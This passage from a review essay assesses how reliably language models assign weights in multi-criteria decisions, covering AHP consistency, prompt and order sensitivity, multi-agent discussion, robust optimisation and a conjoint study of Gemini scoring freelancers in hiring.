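Wang and colleagues report far higher agreement, and put "human expert level" in their title. Their models graded suppliers as good, fair, average or poor, and also graded customer satisfaction and air quality. According to the abstract, off-the-shelf models were right around 60 per cent of the time. The detailed results for GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from early 2024 or before, are lower with a plain prompt, with F1 scores from 0.31 to 0.60. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both putting cases in the wrong grade and missing cases that belong in a grade. Worked examples, sometimes with an instruction to reason step by step, raised the best score on each task to between 0.72 and 0.78.

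Fine-tuning three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and ChatGLM4-9B, on 500 examples raised F1 scores to between 0.92 and 0.99, with little difference between the models. The paper's figure of about 95 per cent comes from these scores. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original network unchanged.

The meaning of the 95 per cent depends on where the right answers came from. For the suppliers, Wang and colleagues calculated them using AHP combined with a fuzzy-logic method for turning ratings into grades, and the paper describes no panel of experts who made the comparisons. The weights are 56.50 per cent for profit margin, 26.22 for delivery status, 11.75 for shipping mode and 5.53 for market. The same four numbers reappear as the weights of the four shipping modes, from standard class down to same-day delivery.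 Two unrelated questions are very unlikely to produce identical weights unless someone filled in the same matrix for both.

Some of the values are also hard to defend. Within delivery status, early shipment gets 12.40 per cent of the total weight and a cancelled order gets 1.91 per cent, so a higher figure seems to mean a better supplier. But late delivery gets 7.46 per cent and on-time delivery only 4.45 per cent, so a model that reproduced these grades perfectly would score late suppliers above punctual ones.

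The grades for the other two tasks came with datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing website. The paper calls these grades expert evaluations, though it also describes the customer satisfaction data as synthetic.

Fine-tuning on such grades shows that a model can learn a fixed rule from a few hundred examples, and it would learn a bad rule as easily as a good one. If the supplier grade depends only on the categories in the weight table, there are only 400 possible combinations, so the rule isn't complicated. The firm that wrote it could apply it in a spreadsheet without errors. The paper also doesn't compare the fine-tuned models with an ordinary statistical classifier, which might have done as well. The result would be more useful where experts grade cases by judgement and nobody has managed to write down their method, but none of the three tasks clearly tests that.

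Papers that cite the work tend to omit the qualification. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, for example, describes the accuracy as measured "against expert judgments" and the fine-tuned models as close to expert level.

### Comparing the weights themselves

A few researchers have compared the weights that people and models assign. *Large language models as virtual experts* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the siting of solar power plants. Ten experts from the region and six language models weighted 14 criteria, covering the solar resource, terrain, environmental constraints and connections to infrastructure. In the best configuration, the correlation between the model's weights and the experts' consensus was 0.838. The researchers consider this close to the usual level of agreement between experts. Prompting a model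 to act as a panel of experts worked better than asking it to reason step by step or giving it minimal context.

The 0.838 figure is for the best configuration, which the researchers could identify because they had ten experts to compare it with. A planner who uses a language model because no experts are available cannot identify it this way and should expect a lower figure. The models also systematically gave too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure, which would tend to favour a steep site near a power line over a flat one further away. Averaging several models won't remove a bias they share. Memduhoğlu and colleagues present their work as a way to study how models make decisions, and do not recommend replacing experts with models in high-stakes energy projects.

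A model's judgements can correlate highly with an expert's and still lead to a different decision. The buyer in the first section gave quality, cost and delivery weights of 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, and narrowly preferred Supplier B. If a model's weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the criteria would be in the same order and the correlation with the buyer's weights would be 0.99, but Supplier A would win by 7.3 to 6.7. Wu and colleagues cite a model, fine-tuned on agricultural documents, whose assessments also had a correlation of 0.99 with those of experts. Whether such assessments would lead to the same choice as the experts' depends on how close the options are.

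*Retrieval over Response* (2026), a Tsinghua University study of wildfire risk, had much worse results. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored the importance of 16 factors such as slope, wind speed and distance from roads. The researchers turned the scores into weights and compared them with expert weights from a published study. When the models received only the list of factors, the average correlation was 0.009, which is effectively no agreement. Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.1.

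The researchers tried three ways of improving this. In the first, the models debated their scores over several rounds. These soon agreed almost completely, but the correlation with the experts rose only to 0.181. In the second, the models received the full text of 11 research papers on wildfire risk, and the average correlation was 0.081. In the third, the researchers extracted the weights from those papers (seven of the 11 gave any) and put them in the prompt as a table. The average correlation then rose to 0.598, and no model fell below 0.53.

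Most of that gain may come from copying. The models received weights that other experts had chosen for the same kind of problem, and produced weights somewhat like another expert's. The study doesn't report how well a plain average of the extracted weights would have done, so it can't show that the models added anything.

The models may still know something about wildfires. The benchmark is one published study, and the researchers acknowledge that another, equally valid one could have changed the results. As with the car buyer's safety criterion, the right weight for a factor also depends on its range, and the list of factors didn't include ranges. Slope, for example, deserves a large weight in a landscape that runs from valley floors to steep mountainsides and almost none on a plain. The solar study had a better standard, the consensus of ten people from the region, and far better results,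 but its models and prompts were also different, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the standard mattered.

Some researchers don't compare the model with human experts. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), ChatGPT 5 plays a panel of experts and sets the weights of ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for security training. The researchers explain that consulting a large pool of real experts takes too much time and effort. Avoiding that work is the method's main attraction, but it leaves them with nothing to check the weights against.

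### Frontier models

Almost all the models in these comparisons are well behind the strongest of 2026, and few comparisons of weights include newer models. The closest recent evidence is about business advice. *EuroExec*, by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues at the company Sovrano AI (2026), uses 413 questions collected from 47 professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management. Each question describes a realistic European business problem and comes with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should contain. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. An answer counted as solving the problem if it met at least 60 per cent of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning and local knowledge.

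Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.5 51.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 34.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.9 per cent. Human experts, who answered 33 of the questions, solved 92.4 per cent. The graders preferred the human answer to every model's answer 74 per cent of the time.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The people who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the questions and helped to write the checklists used to mark them. On the general qualities, where this advantage matters less, the human answers averaged 4.33 and Fable 5's averaged 4.14. The questions were also selected to be hard for language models, but not to be hard for people. The question writers had to rewrite each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 per cent of the checklist.

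Still, the graders strongly preferred the human answers, and that preference doesn't depend directly on the checklist. For weighted decisions, the study mainly shows that models can write fluent advice and still omit considerations that a practitioner thinks are essential, just as a short list of criteria can. It doesn't measure how the models traded those considerations off against each other.

### When the experts disagree

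The EuroExec graders often disagreed with each other. When two of them ranked the same six answers, the average Kendall's tau was 0.34, so they ordered about two-thirds of the pairs of answers the same way, compared with half by chance. They agreed somewhat more about the checklists, with a tau of 0.43, presumably because it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions something than on how good it is.

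In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave scores from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158. A language model's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of all 16. These figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the model was a better expert than the people. An average of 16 people is much less erratic than any one of them, so anyone will tend to agree with it more. If the experts' scores were about equally spread out, a typical expert would have had a correlation of roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model still did better than that, so it was good at predicting the experts' average scores.

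Whether the experts' average is the right target for a model depends on why the experts differ. If they are all estimating the same thing and make independent errors, averaging removes much of the error. If they want different things, the average may not reflect what any of them wants. Suppose that five managers put 0.8 of the weight on quality and 0.2 on cost, while five others do the reverse. The average weight is 0.5 for each criterion, so a model that proposes equal weights matches the average exactly but disagrees with all ten managers.

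Arnal and colleagues make a related criticism of using models as judges. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rankings of the answers agreed with individual graders more than the graders agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.47. But the model scored the best systems too high and the worst too low, and its ranking didn't show how much the experts' opinions varied.

Agreement between models does not mean that they agree with people either. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models assessed research on microbes and cancer. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and more than the experts agreed among themselves. This was partly because the experts wrote shorter answers, which left less text to overlap, but similar training data may also have contributed. A panel of models can therefore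 be unanimous without providing several independent opinions.

Even perfect agreement with an expert on the final choice would not show that a model weights the criteria as the expert does. The buyer prefers Supplier B to Supplier A, and so would a model that put 0.9 of the weight on quality and 0.05 each on cost and delivery. Suppose a third supplier scores 7 for quality, 9 for cost and 8 for delivery. The buyer's weights would put it ahead of B by 7.58 to 7.07, because it is almost as good and much cheaper, but the model's weights would still favour B by 7.75 to 7.15.

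## Do the weights stay the same when the question is asked differently?

If the suppliers and the buyer's needs stay the same, the weights shouldn't depend on how someone asks the question. They should change when circumstances do. If the buyer's factory runs short of parts, for example, delivery deserves more weight. Researchers have tested whether language models answer consistently by repeating a prompt, rewording it, swapping the order of the options, and letting several instances of a model discuss their weights. Most of the models were small or fairly old, and their answers often changed.

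### Rewording the prompt

Deniz (2026), in *LLMs-Based Weighting for MCDM*, asked the free version of ChatGPT to weight the six criteria of the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index, which compares how well countries handle the movement of goods. (The World Bank weights them equally.) On 30 May 2025, Deniz gave ChatGPT the role of either a supply chain director or an academic, and tried four prompts with each role. One simply asked for weights that add up to 1. Two added an example, a set of weights from a published study. The fourth led up to the weights with questions about which criteria mattered most and least. In the academic role, ChatGPT gave these weights:

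| Prompt | Customs | Infrastructure | International shipments | Competence and quality | Timeliness | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| With first example | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| With second example | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Step by step | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Infrastructure tied for the highest weight under the simple request but had the lowest under the step-by-step prompt. Suppose two countries have the same scores, except that one is a point better on infrastructure and the other is a point better on international shipments. The country with better infrastructure wins by 0.05 under the simple request and loses by 0.14 under the step-by-step prompt.

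When the prompt contained an example, ChatGPT came close to copying its weights. In three of the four cases, every weight was within 0.02 of the example's. In the fourth, which paired the director with the first example, the largest gap was 0.043. The wildfire models in the previous section may have done much the same when their prompt included a table of published weights. Someone who adds an example only to show the format they want can therefore get weights close to the example's.

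Deniz reports one answer to each prompt, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from the randomness in ChatGPT's answers. The prompts also named no country or industry, though ChatGPT wrote that the weights for customs and international shipments should depend on how a country trades. Some of the variation may therefore come from asking a question that has no single right answer.

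### Repeating the prompt and swapping the options

In their study of healthcare operations, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues repeated their prompts and changed the order of the options. One experiment is about a hospital emergency department that can send patients with minor injuries to a separate unit. Opening the unit for longer shortens the average wait but takes more staff time. The researchers took 11 ways of running the department from an earlier simulation. None dominated another, so choosing between any two meant trading waiting time against opening hours.

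The models were Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, two small open models, with reasoning before answering switched off. Each model played three roles, representing patients, physicians and hospital operations. In each role it chose between two configurations at a time, with every pair shown in both orders.

The researchers did not ask for weights here. They estimated them from the choices, using a model that allows for the order:

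P(choosing the shorter wait) = σ(θ_w·Δw − θ_c·Δc + γ·z)

Δw is how much shorter the wait is, as a fraction of a 15-minute range, and Δc is how many more hours the unit opens, as a fraction of a 63-hour range. The coefficients θ_w and θ_c measure how strongly each difference affects the choice. The order term is γ·z, where z is 1 if the option with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the total into a probability. The weight on waiting is θ_w/(θ_w + θ_c).

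Suppose one option has a 90-minute wait and 60 opening hours a week, and the other has a 94-minute wait and 48 opening hours. If θ_w is 6, θ_c is 2 and γ is 2, the model picks the option with the shorter wait 96 per cent of the time when it comes first and 31 per cent when it comes second. The weight on waiting is 0.75 either way, because γ is not used to calculate it. Reporting only the 0.75 would hide the fact that the order usually decides this choice.

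To find out whether waiting times and opening hours mattered at all, Boresta and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's choices on 24 of the pairs and used it to predict new choices on the other 31. They compared it with a simpler formula that used only the order of the options. They scored both formulas by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the model's actual choice, so lower is better. They also added five pairs in which one option had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours, and showed each pair in both orders.

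| Model and role | Reduction in Brier score | Same choice in both orders | Chose the dominating option | Weight on waiting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.006 | 26% | 7 of 10 | 0.70 (0 to 1) |
| 9B, physician | 0.002 | 19% | 9 of 10 | 1.00 (0 to 1) |
| 9B, operations | 0.002 | 23% | 8 of 10 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1) |
| 27B, patient | 0.075 | 35% | 10 of 10 | 0.75 (0.71 to 1) |
| 27B, physician | 0.009 | 29% | 10 of 10 | 0.72 (0.67 to 1) |
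| 27B, operations | 0.071 | 61% | 10 of 10 | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) |

The waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions in only two of the six cases, the 27B model as patient and as operations. In the other four, the 95 per cent interval for the improvement included zero.

The 9B model chose the first option between 85 and 90 per cent of the time. Both formulas predicted that it would do so in every new comparison, so they were equally accurate. The full formula's accuracy, 87 per cent for the patient role, therefore does not show that the researchers had discovered the model's preferences. The better option came second in 15 comparisons across the three roles, and the 9B model chose the dominated option in six of these, or 40 per cent. It never chose the dominated option when the better one came first.

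The 27B model never chose a dominated option, but it picked the first option 82 per cent of the time when answering as patient and as physician, and 69 per cent as operations. A model that ignored the order would average 50 per cent. Randomness can't easily account for this, because a model that chose at random but ignored the order should make the same choice in both orders at least half the time on average. Five of the six figures in the table are far below that.

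When the researchers repeated a comparison without changing the order of the options, the models gave the same answer 75 to 90 per cent of the time. A model that picked the first option at random 87 per cent of the time, regardless of the numbers, would repeat its answer in about 77 per cent of cases. A model can therefore look consistent when a prompt is repeated, even if it is only favouring the first option.

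The fitted weights are hard to use even where the choices depended on the outcomes. For the 27B model as patient, a weight of 0.75 means that one minute of average waiting is worth about 12.6 opening hours a week, but the interval extends to a weight of 1, at which opening hours don't matter at all. Swapping the options is a simple check that can reveal a problem that repetition misses, though these results come from one family of small models without reasoning and don't show how strongly order affects the best models of 2026.

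### Comparing criteria in pairs

Swapping the order can also be part of setting the weights, as in *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which weights the criteria that developers use to grade a language model's answers. One model checks an answer against the criteria, such as whether it is factually correct, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With equal weights, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong can beat a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing line.

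Yang and colleagues ask a model which of two criteria is more important for the question at hand, instead of asking it to assign all the weights at once. They put every pair to the model in both orders. If it names the same criterion both times, they score that criterion as more important by a fixed factor. If the answers differ, or the model considers the two equally important, they give the pair a 1, for equal importance. The weights come from the eigenvector of the resulting matrix, as in the analytic hierarchy process. If the matrix's consistency ratio is too high, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier answers and reasons in the prompt. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower.

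Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to set the weights and tested them on six collections of paired answers with a known better answer. Accuracy with equal weights ranged from 58.3 to 80.5 per cent. The pairwise weights raised it by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while weights that GPT-4.1 assigned all at once changed it by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. (The paper's headline gain of "up to 5.79%" is relative to the accuracy with equal weights.) The pairwise weights beat the best rival method on each collection by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The researchers chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each collection, which may have helped their method. However, it beat the strongest rival on average across four collections with every ratio of 2 or more that they tried.

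Most of the gain came from asking about one pair at a time. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single prompt, with the same matrix, consistency check and revision, accuracy on one collection fell from 78.3 to 75.8 per cent, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Keeping the separate questions but leaving out the check and revision reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points. However, asking about each pair separately takes many more prompts, as ten criteria need 90 comparisons in each round.

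### What a good consistency ratio shows

The legal study and CritLens, described earlier, also relied on the consistency ratio. A ratio below 0.1 shows only that the judgements in one set are consistent with each other, not that the weights are reliable.

A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the model would give the same judgements again. Even weights made up at random would get a ratio of zero if we turned them into pairwise comparisons. So would each row of Deniz's table, yet the weight for infrastructure ranges from 0.08 to 0.20 across the rows.

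The consistency ratio also doesn't show that the judgements had anything to do with the criteria. Suppose a model always picks the criterion named first, and the buyer asks about each pair once, with quality before cost and cost before delivery. The model will pick quality over cost, quality over delivery and cost over delivery. If each preference counts as a ratio of 2, the weights are 0.49 for quality, 0.31 for cost and 0.20 for delivery, and the consistency ratio is about 0.05, well below the usual limit of 0.1. If the buyer reverses the order, delivery gets 0.49 and quality gets 0.20, but the consistency ratio is the same.

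Asking about each pair in both orders stops the list order from determining the weights, but it improves the consistency ratio even further. The model's two answers contradict each other on every pair, so Yang and colleagues' rule gives every pair a 1, which makes all the weights equal and the ratio exactly zero. An analyst would have to check how often the two orders disagreed to discover that the model's answers showed no preference.

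Sensible judgements can also fail the consistency test. If quality beats cost and cost beats delivery, each by a ratio of 3, perfect consistency requires quality to beat delivery by a ratio of 9. A method that records every preference as a 3 produces a consistency ratio of about 0.12, above the usual limit, even though the order of the three criteria contains no contradiction. Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvector still ranks the criteria correctly in such cases, and they treat the ratio only as a relative measure of contradiction.

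Some specialists in the analytic hierarchy process have similar doubts about the consistency ratio when people make the judgements. *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak, 2025) reviews 24 recent articles on consistency. In one, simulations by Sato and Tan found no significant correlation between the ratio and two measures of decision quality, including how well the weights fitted human perceptions. In another, Bose argues that the 0.1 limit produces false positives for small matrices and false negatives for large ones. A third compares 18 inconsistency measures and finds no agreed definition of what they should measure.

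Maceika and colleagues are especially critical of programs that alter a person's comparisons until the ratio is low enough. One such program gets it below 0.0001, but the resulting weights may no longer reflect what the person meant. The researchers would rather have a language model explain to people where their judgements conflict, so that people can decide what to change. If a language model made the original judgements, there is no person's intention to check the changes against.

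### Letting several agents discuss

In several of the systems described earlier, instances of a model play different experts or stakeholders. If these agents discuss their weights, they might correct one another's mistakes, but they might also lose the differences that were the reason for using several agents. Boresta and colleagues tested this in their other experiment, about scheduling appointments at an outpatient clinic.

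Three agents running on Qwen3.5-4B, an even smaller model, rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. The intake agent represented patients, the provider agent represented the clinician, and the scheduler agent represented the efficient use of the clinic's time. The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic during the day, then made versions in which patients were waiting longer or the session was running late. They also tried prompts with no description. Each agent rated each version 20 times. To get the agent's weights, the researchers averaged its ratings for each criterion and divided each average by the sum of the three averages.

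Before any discussion, the agents responded sensibly to the changes. When the displayed average wait rose by 25 to 40 minutes, their ratings for waiting rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points. When the session was running late, their ratings for overtime rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. The agents also favoured the criteria that matched their roles. Without a clinic description, for example, the intake agent gave waiting time 0.142 more weight than the other two did on average. But the role descriptions already included many of these priorities. The provider's prompt, for instance, mentioned limiting work after the scheduled end of the session. The results therefore aren't strong evidence that the agents understand what real patients or clinicians want.

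The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's numbers, and in the other they also exchanged one-sentence reasons and objections. In both, the researchers instructed them to stay faithful to their roles and not to change their ratings merely to reach a consensus. For comparison, the researchers used a formula, much like Vahidnia's procedure, that moved every rating 35 per cent of the way towards the group's average in each round without prompting the model again.

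With three agents and four versions of the clinic prompt, there were 12 chances to see whether an agent still gave its own criterion more weight than the others did:

| | More weight than the others | No clear difference | Less weight than the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging numbers and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
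| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

After exchanging numbers, the provider agent gave overtime less weight than its colleagues did in all four versions. The formula was bound to keep the differences, because it shrinks the gaps between ratings without changing their order. The formula's 12 out of 12 therefore shows only that averaging preserves the differences better than discussion does, not that it involves better judgement.

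Discussion also weakened the agents' response to the state of the clinic. When the session was running late, the agents raised their overtime ratings by an average of 2.5 points before discussion, 1.0 after exchanging numbers and 1.3 after exchanging arguments. The average rise for waiting time fell from 0.59 points to 0.29 after they exchanged numbers and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. Averaging by formula changed neither average rise. In the later rounds of argument, 96 per cent of valid replies cited another agent's argument. Only 9 per cent of replies listed the average wait among the facts used, even in the version where the wait was longer.

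The discussion did not always bring the agents closer to agreement. The spread of their weights fell by more than 40 per cent when they had no clinic description, but roughly doubled when the session was running late. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because the weights before the discussion were averages of 20 answers, while those afterwards came from single answers in whole numbers, which vary more. The agents' remaining disagreements no longer followed their roles, so a manager would be mistaken to read the final weights as the views of patients, clinicians and schedulers.

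Some of this change could come from rewording the question or asking it again, rather than from hearing from the other agents. The discussion used a new prompt, and Boresta and colleagues did not test a version in which each agent revised its ratings alone. Whatever the cause, anyone using the procedure would still get different weights by including a discussion.

The change was large enough to affect the schedule. The researchers used the weights to book seven patients into a five-hour session. For the ordinary version of the clinic, the average weights before discussion produced a schedule with a total of 86 minutes of waiting and no idle time or overtime. After either kind of discussion, the weights produced a schedule with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Averaging by formula led to the same schedule as before.

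### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

If the weights won't settle down, an analyst can look for an option that does reasonably well across all the plausible ones. Boresta and colleagues do this with robust optimisation. They first collect the weights that the agents gave and define a range for each criterion. In the clinic experiment, this runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They then choose the option x that solves

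min over x of [ max over w in U of Σⱼ wⱼ·fⱼ(x) ]

Here fⱼ(x) is how badly option x does on criterion j, so lower totals are better, and U contains every set of weights that stays within the ranges and adds up to 1. A computer finds each option's highest total over the weights in U, then picks the option for which this total is lowest. Because the total is linear in the weights, its highest value always occurs at a corner of U, so the computer needs to check only the corners.

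The clinic's 120 possible schedules gave only five distinct results that no other schedule dominated. In the argument version, with the session running late, the weights averaged 0.405 for waiting, 0.178 for idle time and 0.418 for overtime. Under these averages, the best schedule had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. But the weight on waiting could be as high as 0.554, which would make 50 minutes of waiting score much worse. The robust method therefore selected the schedule with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Compared with the first schedule, its total was 3.2 per cent worse with the average weights but 4.4 per cent better in the worst case.

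In the clinic experiment, the robust method and the average weights led to different schedules in 10 of 16 cases. In the emergency department, they led to different configurations in five of six. With the 27B model as the patient, for example, the robust configuration had the minor injuries unit open for 18 fewer hours a week, and the average wait was about a minute longer.

These counts depend partly on which single set of weights an analyst would otherwise have used. In one of the ten clinic cases, the two schedules were almost tied, with totals only 0.01 per cent apart under the average weights. In the emergency department, the average weight comes from refitting the choice formula to simulated data many times. The robust choices differ from those based on the original fitted weight in only three of six cases, all with the 9B model. Even so, these cases show that the weights can be uncertain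 enough to change the decision.

Robust optimisation also takes the ranges and scales as given. In the clinic calculations, 120 minutes of waiting counts the same as 60 minutes of idle time or overtime before weighting. The agents rated the criteria without seeing those figures, so their ratings have the same defect as importance weights people give without knowing the ranges. If all the agents share a mistaken view of what matters, the right weights may lie outside U.

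For the 9B model as patient and as physician, the weight on waiting could take any value in the full range from 0 to 1. The robust method gave the same configuration for both, with a wait of about 90 minutes and 46 opening hours a week. It would have given that configuration for any agent with the same range, including one that always picked the first option.

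## Can the weights a model uses be measured?

Researchers can estimate a model's weights from its answers, without asking the model to state them. Boresta and colleagues, for example, estimated the weight on waiting time from a model's choices between ways of running an emergency department. Other researchers have run larger experiments of this kind on hiring, immigration and the grading of text. They vary the options systematically, record the model's answers and work out which weights best reproduce them. These are fitted weights, as opposed to the stated weights that a model gives when asked.

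### Working back from the answers

Experimenters usually call the things they vary attributes rather than criteria, because a test can include things that ought not to count, such as a candidate's name. Suppose a firm has a model score freelancers from 0 to 10 and wants to know how much experience and the daily rate matter. It writes four profiles that differ only in these two attributes, and the model scores them as follows:

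| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| High experience | 8 | 7 |
| Low experience | 6 | 5 |

The experienced candidates average 7.5 and the inexperienced ones 5.5, so the effect of experience is 2 points. The cheap candidates average 7 and the expensive ones 6, so the effect of the rate is 1 point. Every score in the table equals 5, plus 2 if the candidate is experienced and plus 1 if the rate is low.

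The calculation works because the firm tested all four combinations. Real freelancers with more experience tend to charge more, so a sample of real profiles might contain only the two that scored 7 and 6. The 1-point difference would then combine the benefit of experience with the penalty for a higher rate, and no calculation could separate them. A test that includes every combination is called a full factorial design. If there are too many combinations to test, researchers draw profiles at random instead.

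Now suppose the model gives the last candidate, who is inexperienced and expensive, a 3 instead of a 5. The average effects become 3 points for experience and 2 for a low rate. But a low rate still adds 1 point for an experienced candidate and now adds 3 for an inexperienced one, so the average of 2 is wrong for both.

R-squared, the usual measure of fit, would not reveal this problem. It is the share of the variation in the scores that a formula accounts for, from 0 to 1. The best formula that only adds the two effects has an R-squared of 0.93, even though it misses each of the four scores by half a point. To find the problem, the firm has to add an interaction term, which lets the effect of one attribute depend on another.

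The average also depends on the mix of profiles in the test. If three-quarters of the candidates had been experienced, the average effect of the rate would have been 1.5 points instead of 2. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity that political scientists usually estimate, the average marginal component effect, as the effect of changing one attribute from one level to another, averaged over a particular distribution of all the other attributes. A conditional version gives the effect within a subgroup, such as inexperienced candidates.

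Researchers can also collect choices instead of scores. Market researchers call both methods conjoint analysis. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), they first asked people to rate complete product descriptions, and later turned to choices between products because these are closer to real purchases. In the usual version, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes, each person chooses between two or more profiles whose attributes the researcher has set at random. For two profiles, A and B, a logit model then estimates a coefficient βⱼ for each attribute:

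P(choosing A over B) = σ( Σⱼ βⱼ·(x_Aj − x_Bj) )

Here x_Aj is the level of attribute j in profile A, and σ is the same function as in the emergency department experiment. If the profiles differ in only one attribute, a coefficient of 0 means the model picks each profile half the time. A coefficient of 1 means it picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a coefficient of 2 means 88 per cent.

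Like a swing weight, a fitted effect always applies to a specific change, such as from one year of experience to five.

### Gemini as a recruiter

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on hiring. All five researchers work for Malt, the European online freelance marketplace they studied. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because Malt was already using it, which makes the study a rare test of a model in commercial use, but the company had an interest in the result.

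Hoffmann and colleagues created 10,800 profiles of web developers in France. The profiles varied in skills, years of experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, previous employers and education. The first name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The researchers also wrote 16 project briefs, all asking for five years of experience and offering €400 a day. The briefs differed in the size of the client, the recruiter's first name, and whether the work was full-time or on site. (The values listed for the profiles would give 21,600 combinations, twice the number reported, so the design may not have crossed every attribute with every other.)

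Gemini received each of the 172,800 pairs of profile and brief three times. It gave the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. Its scores were very stable, and only 2.48 per cent of the pairs got different scores on different runs. The researchers then fitted a linear model to the average scores. The effects below are relative to a European man with a master's degree who matches the brief in every respect and has a strong reputation:

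| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
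| Woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

These figures show trade-offs that a client might dispute. A newcomer to the platform with exactly the right skills loses 1.2 points, while an established freelancer who knows the wrong framework loses 0.7, so the established freelancer would usually score higher. Completing one project cuts the newcomer's penalty to 0.56.

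Gemini also marked freelancers down for charging less than the client offered, although a low rate saves the client money. In one justification, it wrote that a low rate may indicate limited experience, which Hoffmann and colleagues connect with economic theories in which a low price signals low quality. But the profile already stated the freelancer's experience, and the prompt asked for the score before the justification, so the justification cannot have influenced the score. The experiment therefore doesn't show why Gemini penalised low rates.

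The linear model had an R-squared of 0.90. A random forest, a statistical method that can pick up interactions, reached 0.93 on the same data. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Gemini behaves in this setting "as if it applies a weighted sum", which fairly describes the overall pattern. However, most of the linear model's fit comes from one attribute, which lowers the scores of a third of the profiles by 2.25 points. This penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores (standard deviation 1.3).

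The remaining 10 per cent of the variation corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 points. This is larger than the penalty for having close but not identical skills, so the fitted weights could easily rank two similar candidates in the wrong order. Gemini's scores hardly changed between runs, so randomness cannot explain the errors. Some may come from rounding, and the rest from things that a plain sum leaves out.

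### Different weights for different people

On average, the names had close to zero effect. Hoffmann and colleagues then added interaction terms to see whether Gemini treated the other attributes differently depending on the name. With a woman's name, the penalties were larger for a low rate and for experience in a different industry, and smaller for a high rate and for too little experience.

The paper gives enough figures for Arabic names to show how the differences cancel out. A perfect candidate with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points lower than one with a European man's name. The penalty for having no reputation was 0.068 points larger for the Arabic name, so an otherwise perfect newcomer scored 0.094 points lower with that name than with the European one. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller, so an inexperienced candidate scored 0.045 points higher with the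 Arabic name. Reporting only the average effect of the name would have hidden both differences.

The paper says that Gemini applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which is a strong claim for effects this small. On Gemini's scale, 0.094 points is less than one percentage point of hiring probability. The conclusion also says that Gemini penalizes minority candidates more for weaker signals, such as a partial match in skills. But in the results, the penalty for a distant skills match was slightly smaller for Arabic names. Differences this small matter mainly when candidates are nearly tied, though that may happen often on a large platform.

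Hoffmann and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on human recruiters, so it can't show whether people would weigh the same profiles differently. They propose to run it with recruiters who would later receive real recommendations based on their answers, which would give them a reason to answer honestly.

### Choosing between immigrants

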